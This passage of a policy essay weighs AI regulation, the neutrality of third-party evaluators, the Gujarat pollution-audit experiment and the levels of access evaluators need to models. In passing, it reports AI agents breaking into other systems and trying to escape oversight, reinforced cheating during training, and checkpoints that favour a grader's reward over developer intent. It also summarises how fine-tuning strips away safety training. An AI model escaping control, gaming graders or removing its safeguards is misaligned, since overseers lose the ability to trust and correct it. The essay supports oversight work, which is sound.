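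A California court may provide part of the rules. In late September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under the state's computer-access law. The group is asking the court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", according to Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. At that hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the simpler principle that companies should pay for the damage their systems cause.

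Liability rules can cover companies of any size, and they don't require officials to predict how a model will fail. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed. Liability would be a poor defence against a biological weapon, because no developer could pay for the damage, and the victims might never be able to prove which model had helped create it.

The newer AI laws have gaps here too. When amending SB 53, California's legislators narrowed some categories of "critical safety incident" to those that cause harm, so a break-in that injures nobody could go unreported. According to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* found in September that the agent attacks had exposed gaps in state AI laws that left regulators relying on consumer protection law and lawsuits.

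### The case for self-regulation

Some founders and investors would prefer the government not to intervene. Those at Tech Week had a commercial reason, since speakers there expected a hands-off approach to raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. They may still be right, and there are better arguments for self-regulation than profit.

A company can change its tests as soon as it finds a new danger, while a legislature may take years. Liccardo observes in *AI doesn't need regulator it needs referee* that Congress has been debating how to protect children online since the late 1990s. Rules written in haste can also be bad. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that self-serving hype about the July break-in was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

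David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, drew a different conclusion from the speed of AI development. He told the Associated Press that the time between model generations was "measured in weeks" and that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for hard law". A company working at that pace has little time to act on a warning and strong reasons to ignore it. Legislators can also set general duties in law and let a regulator update the technical details.

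Another worry is that government tests would slow American developers and help China. How strong this objection is depends on the rule. SB 53 does not make companies wait for approval, so most of its burden is paperwork. Requiring a licence for every release would be much more likely to cause delays, especially if the government had too few qualified testers. But licensing might also prevent a disaster that would set the industry back much further.

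Critics also fear that regulation would entrench the largest companies, which can best afford lawyers and auditors. Delangue shares the concern about entrenchment and has argued that AI needs competition rather than consolidation. Anthropic supported SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed it, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Labour groups and other civil society organizations also supported the bill, so its backers included more than a company that could be suspected of trying to burden its rivals.

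California's SB 53 protects small companies by giving lighter duties to frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue, but one of these companies could still train a dangerous model. The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a model trained more efficiently could fall outside the law no matter what it can do.

Companies that operate nationally also complain about having to follow different rules in each state. For this reason, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state AI laws. Congress could solve the problem with a single federal standard, but members disagree about whether it should override state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that many Democrats rejected the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, because it would override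 state laws.

Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, were preparing a bill for a federal agency that would set standards, along with an "emergency switch" for shutting down models. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell wanted "constant oversight" of frontier models by both the government and independent experts. An emergency switch would provide a means of enforcement that voluntary evaluators lack, and Cantwell's plan would combine evaluators with rules. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improved the prospects for such bills, but the bills would still need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

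### Why rules need evaluations

Government rules also depend on evaluators. A rule against releasing dangerous models does little unless someone can tell which models are dangerous. SiliconANGLE (2025) published a similar argument that regulation rarely works without verification and that policymakers need independent evidence of whether AI systems meet their standards.

To penalize a company for ignoring a danger threshold in its own framework, California's Attorney General would have to show that the company's model had crossed it. Even with extensive private data on Anthropic's models, METR could say only that they had "plausibly" crossed such a threshold. A company's lawyers could use that uncertainty to contest a penalty.

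The Fable 5 order shows the opposite problem from the one a voluntary evaluator faces. The government had the power to act but, according to Anthropic, shared almost none of its evidence. Anthropic disputed that the technique the government flagged was dangerous and said rival models could do the same thing. An evaluation both sides trusted might not have ended the dispute, but it would have given outsiders a way to judge it.

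Legislators have had to allow for a shortage of evaluators. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits, but only from 2030, so that AI auditing had time to grow. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called it a "nascent industry". The final law dropped the audit requirement. In October, the news organization CalMatters reported that policymakers were still increasingly turning to evaluators, while lawmakers were only learning about the pitfalls.

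Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, thinks there is a more basic problem than a shortage of staff. He argues that traditional regulation won't contain AI's risks because neural networks are so hard to interpret, which limits what any test can show. If he is right, a law that relies on a test score could allow a dangerous model. But this is at least as much of a problem for voluntary evaluators, who use the same tests and have less power to demand other evidence.

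Some useful rules need very little testing. A regulator can require a company to run hacking tests offline, report a break-in or preserve its logs without understanding neural networks. The July break-in was largely a failure of basic safeguards like these. MacCarthy and Beier note that OpenAI's experimenters left the models unmonitored, with enough time and computing power to keep trying to escape.

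Other proposals would give private evaluators a legal role. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the government could certify independent companies to test AI systems, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a similar proposal from the nonprofit Fathom for a government-authorized market of verification organizations. Fathom argues that governments lack the speed and technical capacity to do all the checking themselves.

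Leicht wants people from outside organizations to work inside AI companies permanently so that the government can act in time. He argues that many of the worst risks arise from decisions about how to set up a training run, long before there is a finished model to test. Officials who wait for the release may be too late, and even if they are warned earlier, they still need the legal power to act.

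## Whether third-party reviewers are neutral

Solaiman questioned whether third-party reviewers are neutral, which matters because a government that acts on an outside evaluator's warning has to trust the evaluator. Others had been asking the same question for weeks. In late September, Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "questions abound" about the field's independence and its science.

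"Neutral" can mean at least four things:

- The evaluator has no financial stake in the result. A fee, shares in the developer or the hope of repeat business can all create one.
- The evaluator has no close personal ties to the people under review, such as a spouse, a friend, a former colleague or a likely future boss.
- The evaluator controls the findings. The developer cannot rewrite them, delay them or keep them from the public.
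- The evaluator has no prior commitment about which risks matter, and so does not go in looking for one kind of danger and ignoring the rest.

An evaluator who fails one of these tests may still be right. But much of the evidence from inside AI companies is secret, so readers often have to decide whether to believe an evaluator whose work they can't check.

The test about prior commitments is the hardest to pass. Money, friendship or a developer's veto can change an evaluator's answer, while a prior commitment affects which questions the evaluator asks. Somebody with no view about which risks matter would not know what to test. Asking evaluators to state their priorities, and letting in other people who have different ones, is more realistic. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the choice of risks as part of independence, arguing that outside evaluations often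 have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest, "including in choosing which risks to evaluate for".

### Three kinds of evaluator

The table gives rough verdicts on three kinds of evaluator.

| | No financial stake | No personal ties | Control over findings | No prior commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that the developer pays | Fails | Often passes | Depends on the contract | Often passes, though the client may set the questions |
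| Government institute under political direction | Passes | Varies by official | Weak if politicians can hold back reports | Changes with the administration |
| Grant-funded nonprofit with staff from one movement | Passes in part, since donors may have stakes | Fails | Depends on the terms of access | Fails |

#### A firm that the developer pays

CalMatters described AI evaluators as people who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". That description fits Accenture's work for Anthropic, though not the whole field. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen also evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi. A firm that evaluates systems for a client has a reason to keep that client happy, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

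A business may do better on the other tests of neutrality, because its staff need not have friends at the developer or hold any particular theory about AI. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives saw the existing safety groups as too close to the top AI companies, and that businesses and startups were another option. Choosing them could replace reviewers who have personal ties to the companies with reviewers who have a financial stake.

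The client can also influence what the firm looks at. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lets developers engage outside assessors at whatever times and depths are likely to be most informative. This makes practical sense because the developer knows its model best, but an evaluator can answer every question honestly and still miss a problem the client did not ask about.

#### A government institute

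The US government's AI evaluator, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a small division of the Commerce Department. It doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it does answer to politicians. The day before Disrupt opened, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

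In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (AP, in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The center had no permanent head. The government had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

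Critics worried that officials might alter or tone down the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the president could make the center more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to increase it.

While the reports stay unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has altered a finding. This matters for Solaiman's argument because, if reviewers' lack of neutrality is a reason to want government rules, the government's own reviewers must be neutral too.

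#### A grant-funded nonprofit

Of these reviewers, METR is the most financially independent. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, and it was not paid to test Mythos 5.1. But its control over its findings has varied with the terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, and the following month it redacted most of the best evidence from METR's work.

METR also has a clear view about which risks matter. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024) that METR's mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff happening". An organization with that purpose will test whether a model can hack computers long before it tests whether a chatbot gives worse advice to poor people. Specializing is fine, but a good report from METR doesn't provide evidence about risks it did not examine.

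Barnes had spent three years at OpenAI. TIME reported that she left in 2022 partly because she thought a "neutral third-party organization" should be developing evaluations. She described herself as one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees. Former staff like her are hard to classify because they have friends at the company but may have left over disagreements with it.

### The September dispute over effective altruism

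Amodei's September essay gave METR as an example of the evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. Within days, critics attacked the group's ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members consider AI one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

The crudest attack appeared in the New York Post on 15 September. In *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists*, Barrabi (2026) traced METR's roots to key figures in effective altruism. He noted that the movement's followers had once included Sam Bankman-Fried, an early investor in Anthropic who went to prison after his cryptocurrency business collapsed. Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic is not evidence about METR's work. Barrabi also presented METR as Amodei's chosen reviewer, although Amodei had named it only as an example, writing "such as METR".

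Gyges made a more careful case the next day, using METR's own disclosures. METR had said that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praised METR's candour but thought it had understated the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. By that standard, Gyges argued, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

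Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the July break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. This answers the most serious version of the charge, that an investigator's husband helped govern the company while she was investigating it. Readers of the investigation might still want to know about the marriage, which is a reason to disclose such ties. AI companies and safety officials defended the field more generally, saying that AI research had always been a small, close-knit community and that people from frontier companies were well suited to evaluating models. This is probably true and explains why the ties exist, but they could still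 be harmful.

Critics make two main complaints about METR, which imply opposite biases. Friends at Anthropic might make an evaluator too lenient, while a belief that AI could destroy humanity might make the same person too alarmed. There is no reason to expect these biases to cancel out. In October, METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate", which is some evidence against leniency, though METR also accepted the company's main conclusion.

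Some critics think METR is too worried about AI, but others share the movement's fears and think evaluators do too little. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a member of the AI safety community who wants to prevent extinction, argues that the community's flagship project has ended up helping the AI companies. It names METR, the UK institute and Apollo Research, another evaluator.

#### Who pays the evaluators

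METR refuses money from frontier developers, but this policy doesn't address where its donors' money comes from. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, including METR, and concluded that many belonged to a network that had grown with effective altruist funding. He described billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluation groups, with staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluation groups.

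One of his examples is Page Hedley, who leads Guidelight, a Forum member. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. Bak-Coleman asked how people would react if oil companies' investors funded a charity that paid for environmental inspectors.

The comparison is fair as a point about public trust, but it is weaker as evidence of influence, because a donor who owns shares in an AI company may never discuss an evaluation with anyone. Bak-Coleman expected defenders to point out that some donors had moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees had sold theirs. He answered that his point was about the structure and how it looks to the public, not about anyone's intentions. Showing that a donor had changed a particular finding would take different evidence.

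### The harms evaluators may overlook

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, published *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* on 15 September. In it, Miranda Bogen and two co-authors warned that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". They said it could also fail to examine the main ways AI causes harm, or neglect the harms that affect people most.

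Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Job applicants could therefore hear that the city had dealt with biased hiring software and be no better off, while employers could present a completed audit as proof of good conduct.

In a second September paper, CDT described two other ways companies could benefit, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The first is capture, in which the people overseeing an industry come to serve its interests. The second is a "regulatory moat", in which compliance costs so much that small companies cannot compete with large ones. CDT also noted that the industry's proposals for outside evaluation mostly target catastrophic risk, which may leave out harms to civil rights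 and liberties.

OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* supports that concern. It lists biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) as examples of what independent evaluators test for. The examples don't include unfair treatment by a landlord's or employer's software. But evaluators do give everyday harms some attention, as Transluce's work on mental health shows.

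The industry's priorities have a reasonable defense, since a biological attack would be far worse than a biased hiring tool and discrimination is already illegal. But a law against discrimination helps only if someone can detect violations, which may take an evaluation. New York's experience also suggests that testing for ordinary harms isn't enough if the audits have no effect. Bogen has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

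CDT is not a neutral judge of these priorities either. It campaigns for civil rights and belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, and Bogen used to lead responsible AI strategy at Meta.

### The Gujarat pollution audits

There is little direct evidence on how payment affects AI evaluators, but a large experiment in Gujarat, India, tested the effect on pollution auditors. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its pollution and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

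Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to try a different system. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. For two years, a randomly chosen half used the new system while the rest kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
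- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central pool. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than a proper audit would usually cost.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the more accurate half received 52,500.

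Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit, often placing them just below it. The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations at the factories where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not come from using different auditors.

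The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the readings vary. Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, so those factories faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at treated factories when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but they did not randomize it separately from the other changes. They also cautioned that the results might not apply to other industries or countries.

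#### What carries over to AI

The incentive behind the false reports should also apply to AI evaluators. An auditor whom the client can replace has something to gain from a reputation for leniency. Evaluators who take no fee can have a similar incentive, because they can't work unless companies give them access. The experiment also suggests that professional certificates and limits on repeat business are weak protection when the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The same auditing firms behaved differently under different rules, which gives some reason to worry more about evaluators' incentives than about their characters.

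The biggest difference is that Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an established way to measure it, so a second team could show that the first was wrong. AI evaluators have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is, so two honest experts can look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

More than thirty audit firms worked in the Gujarat experiment each year, whereas only a handful of companies train frontier models and few organizations have the skills to assess them. Gujarat's regulator could also act on a bad report, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the year before the study. A voluntary evaluator's report is not backed by such enforcement. The experiment changed the auditors' financial incentives, but it did not test remedies for ideological commitments or for honest evaluators who look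 for the wrong danger.

### What could make evaluators more neutral

With pooled funding, which Anthropic has said it would prefer, developers would no longer pay evaluators directly. But a pool does little for neutrality if the company can still choose who gets the money. Duflo and colleagues make this point about Gujarat, where factories could have kept looking for lenient auditors even if a central fund had paid auditors a fixed fee.

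The pool would also have to be large enough to pay for expensive tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one outside tester said he could not responsibly test a model's ability to exploit unpublished software flaws without buying information about them. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test that used ten would cost up to $1 million before anyone was paid to run it. A low flat fee would encourage evaluators to skip such tests, much as Gujarat's auditors seem to have skipped measurements.

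Random assignment would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. A simple lottery might assign a biologist to judge a model's hacking skills, so each type of risk would need its own list of qualified evaluators. Companies would also object to admitting people they had not vetted, particularly people who might evaluate a competitor next. The Illinois audit requirement that begins in 2028 could give regulators a reason to work out these details. Even a short list would help, as long as developers could not remove evaluators for writing unfavorable reports.

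A second team could catch a biased result by repeating the evaluation, without knowing whether money, friendship or ideology caused the bias. That team would need an unchanged copy of the model, the original logs and the same level of access. Where nobody knows the right answer, it would be a mistake to reward the teams for agreeing, since they might learn to guess each other's answers. It would be safer to repeat the parts with a definite result, such as whether a model completed a hacking task.

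Surprise checks are also harder to arrange for AI, because a developer can monitor every request that reaches its servers, whereas Gujarat's factories didn't know when the colleges would come. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) makes the related argument that evaluators' independence or results are hard to trust if their own work has no privacy protection.

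The best remedy for evaluators' prior commitments is to use several evaluators whose commitments differ. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible but said the agreements fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. Four evaluators who share donors, former employers and beliefs about AI could easily overlook the same problem. A better mix might include a safety nonprofit, a civil rights group and a commercial security firm, each with the access it needs.

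Disclosure is the easiest remedy and can start immediately. METR's conflict-of-interest policy has a sensible test, in which staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is weaker because METR applies it to itself.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's standard for third-party evaluations. By his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and its rules are lenient about family and friends. Donors can also hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. His worst case is an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the developer during the evaluation.

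Stricter wording would easily close most of those gaps. But disclosure only shows readers that a conflict exists. They still have to guess how much it affected the findings, which is very hard if the evidence is secret. Barring reviewers from taking a job at the developer for a year or two after the review would do more to address that particular conflict, although it might deter some of the few people qualified to do the work.

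### Hugging Face's own interests

Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, would not pass all four tests either. It has a financial stake in openness and a long-standing commitment to it, and Solaiman used to work at OpenAI. Hugging Face was also the victim of OpenAI's July break-in, so it would be an awkward choice to judge OpenAI's safety.

A change of ownership is about to give Hugging Face another interest. On 3 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the chipmaker had agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) gave no date for completing the purchase, and Xinhua's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for 12.93 bln USD* (2026) also reported it as an agreement.

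Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models from every developer, and that nobody would have to use Nvidia's hardware to build or run models through it. Nvidia has its own reasons to want more open models, since anyone who downloads one needs chips to run it, and Nvidia sells chips. The company has also released more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and Huang called it the platform's largest contributor of open models and data.

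Hugging Face's sale to Nvidia could be a problem for its work on evaluation. Once the sale goes through, Nvidia will own the site that displays the scores while also competing on it. Huang suggested that Nvidia could help improve the platform's model evaluation, but his promises about openness did not cover who would set the evaluation rules. Hugging Face and Anthropic have also discussed having Hugging Face evaluate Anthropic, which competes with Nvidia's models. The AI Evaluator Forum's independence condition would rule this out if Nvidia counts as a frontier company.

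Solaiman could still be right about open access and standardized tests, just as METR could be right about Anthropic's models even if its critics are right about its social ties. Her company's interests are a good reason not to accept its word that publishing a model is safe. They matter much less to her call for reproducible evaluations, because outsiders who can rerun a test don't have to trust the person who proposed it.

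## What open access to models means

Outsiders can rerun a test only if they have access to the model, so Solaiman's position depends largely on what she means by open access. The summary of her Disrupt remarks leaves that unclear, but she has written two papers on the subject.

### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six ways to release a generative AI system, meaning one that produces text, images or other content. She based them on systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

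- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's image generator Imagen began this way.
- Gradual or staged: the developer releases the system in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
- Hosted: people use the model through an app or website, while it runs on the developer's servers. Midjourney, another image generator, is an example.
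- API: programmers can send requests from their own software, as with GPT-3.
- Downloadable: people can download the weights, but the developer may keep other parts private, such as the training data.
- Fully open: everything is public, including the data and the training code. More than 1,000 researchers built the language model BLOOM in this way.

As with GPT-2, Solaiman saw a trade-off along this range between outside scrutiny and control over the risks, and she did not recommend one level for every system. She also wrote that formal audits "cannot be the only insight or governance of a system", and made a similar point at Disrupt three years later.

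Developers do not always get to choose the level of access to their models. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the company first let people use a hosted version.

### Why published weights may not be enough

Two years later, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argued that the debate over open and closed models had been too narrow. A model can be available without being accessible, because people may lack what they need to use it. They divided access into three categories:

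- Resourcing is the hardware and money needed to run or adapt a model.
- Technical usability covers the interfaces, APIs, licences and skills that determine whether someone can work with it.
- Utility is whether the model offers what that person needs, such as their language, the ability to read images, or adequate documentation.

Solaiman illustrated the difference in a May 2025 talk, *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*. ChatGPT is a closed system, but it is so easy to use that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Trump hotel used it to help plan the explosion. Meta had published the weights of its largest Llama 3 model, but many people could not afford to run it.

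The paper compared two open-weight models with two closed ones, chosen because they led a Stanford University leaderboard in early 2025. Solaiman named GPT-4o as one of the four in her talk, but the paper's tables use the older GPT-4. The figures below date from early 2025, and the hardware costs exclude servers and electricity.

| | Weights | Hardware to run it yourself | API price per million tokens of output |
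|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Published | $200,000 to $300,000 | $16 |
| DeepSeek v3 | Published | At least $256,000 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4 | Closed | Not possible | $30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | Not possible | $15 |

A token is a word or part of a word. If a tester asked 10,000 questions and got answers of 1,000 tokens each, the output would cost $300 from GPT-4 and $11 from DeepSeek at these prices. A tester who only wanted a score therefore had no reason to buy processors for either model.

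Solaiman and her co-authors concluded that similar considerations applied to all four models. People could use each one through an API and fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). The conclusion is fair for ordinary users and for software companies choosing a model, but less so for evaluators, because answering some of their questions requires looking inside a model or keeping a copy of it.

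### What evaluators can learn at each level

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what auditors can do with different kinds of access. With black-box access, they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some information about its internal workings, and white-box access gives them full access to the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers such things as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

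A level of access doesn't always include the ones below it, since a company can let people fine-tune a model without showing them its internal workings. But each kind of access lets an evaluator answer questions that would otherwise be impossible or impractical to answer.

#### API queries

An evaluator with ordinary API access can find out whether a model gives dangerous instructions in response to a particular request, something the developer's documents cannot settle. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, partly because the results show how the system would really behave. The same tests work on models with very different designs.

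A good result is harder to interpret. Queries can show that a failure exists but can't prove that there are none, because the number of possible requests is practically unlimited. The evaluator also can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that such safeguards can hide a model's capabilities, and that request limits can leave evaluators with too little data.

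#### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate how close the model came to giving a harmful answer.

If a chatbot gives a recipe for a poison once in every 100,000 attempts, an evaluator who sees only its answers would need about 100,000 attempts to expect a single failure. A service with millions of users might produce one every day. If the API gives probabilities for text that the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can submit a harmful answer and multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the chance that the model would write it. The model's total chance of giving the recipe is at least that high, since it could word the recipe in many other ways.

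#### Fine-tuning

Safety training may teach a model to refuse a task without removing its ability to do it. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model can train it to stop refusing and then test whether it can do the task. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Failure after careful fine-tuning is better evidence than a refusal that the model lacks the ability.

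#### Internal activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes as it turns a prompt into an answer. They can help an evaluator find out whether the model has detected something that does not appear in its answer.

Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to pander to its user. An auditor might worry that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals. An auditor who can only query the model has to collect examples and look for a pattern, but one who also has access to its activations can train a simple program to predict from them whether the user has revealed a political side. If the program fails, the model is less likely to be adapting its answers to the user's politics. This isn't proof, because a better program might succeed.

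#### Weights

Evaluators who have a model's weights can be certain they are testing the same model that somebody tested last year. If they use an API and get a different score, either the model or the test may have changed. Having the weights also lets evaluators keep their questions secret, because they can run the whole test on their own machines.

#### Training data and records

Even someone with the weights may be unable to work out why a model behaves badly. That usually takes records of how the developer trained it. After the July break-in, for example, outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. But the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen during training. Outsiders therefore cannot verify OpenAI's own report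 that complex cheating increased during a training run that contributed to one of the models, and that training then reinforced it.

Apollo Research has shown what an evaluator can learn from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. In July 2026 it published tests on checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that had not included safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier checkpoint chose what a grader would reward over what the developers wanted in 40% of cases, and a later one did so in 87%. A result from one scenario is little evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released, but testing only the final model could not have revealed the trend.

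Most of these records do not come with published weights. An embedded evaluator may therefore know more about how a closed model came to behave as it does than someone who has downloaded an open-weight model knows about that one. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for embedding evaluators because the problem behind the break-in began long before the final model, and testing that model could not have caught it.

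Deeper access raises the developer's risk of leaks, though companies also have a motive to exaggerate that risk. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system than looking at its source code. Google offered no evidence for this sweeping claim, but it is true for some questions. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool rejects qualified women should begin with the tool's decisions.

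### The argument for publishing weights

The main argument for publishing weights is that many people can then check a developer's claims without the developer's permission. A company that grants access can choose friendly reviewers, limit what they look at, or end their access after a bad report, but it has no such control over people who have downloaded the model.

Open access also reduces the influence of reviewers' prior commitments. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing experts by priority area may exclude useful contributions that nobody foresaw. When anyone can test a model, people who care about a neglected harm can test for it without first persuading a company that it matters.

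The history of the field supports this argument. According to Casper and colleagues, most academic work on evaluating AI has used models whose parameters, data and methods were open. Some of this work has also exposed weaknesses in closed models. Researchers used the weights of open models to develop attacks that also worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

Hugging Face had to stop using commercial APIs to read the logs of its own breach, according to a headline from OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Anyone who uses a provider's API is subject to that provider's rules about what the model may do, even when the work is plainly defensive.

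Open access makes independent review possible, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it. Access to widely used training datasets allowed researchers to find child abuse material in them, but many people had already used the same data without noticing it. Checking a large model properly is slow, and a volunteer may have no reason to do it. Paid evaluators make it more likely that someone will check for a particular danger before release.

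The same case for openness applies to governments. In August 2026, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticized a White House plan for evaluating frontier models because the government would not reveal its criteria, its trusted partners or the reasoning behind its decisions. Under such a plan, a government evaluator might have excellent access to a model, but outsiders could not tell whether it had used that access well.

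### Objections to publishing weights

#### Nobody can recall them

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back, even if a tester later finds that it helps with biological weapons. A platform such as Hugging Face can remove the model from its site, which makes it harder to find, but cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

Supporters of openness can answer that a release should be judged by how much danger it adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, another permanent release changes little. Developers can also start with a small or hosted version and watch for trouble, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

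This is a good answer for most models, but not for the first to cross a dangerous threshold, because no equally capable model is available for comparison. That model needs testing while its weights are still private, so open release cannot replace pre-release access for outsiders.

#### Users can remove the safeguards

Anyone with a model's weights and enough skill can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, or run it without the filters its developer would use. Nobody else can monitor how they use it on a private machine.

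The best reply is that closed models have similar weaknesses. People can bypass their rules with deceptive prompts, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also override their safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Researchers also need models they can tamper with to develop safeguards that resist tampering.

If the provider of a closed model notices abuse, it can block the account, fix the filter or withdraw fine-tuning, whereas the publisher of an open model has to rely mainly on the law. This difference may matter little for spam, which can be produced in many other ways, but it matters a great deal for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

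#### Most people lack the hardware

Few universities, let alone individuals, can spend $200,000 or more on processors for one model. Publishing weights might therefore help rival companies more than it helps independent reviewers.

But a few dozen capable groups that the developer did not choose could be enough to check a claim, and they can rent processors by the hour or use the model through a company that hosts it. Some can also use smaller versions. In early 2025, a small model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger R1 could run on a personal computer.

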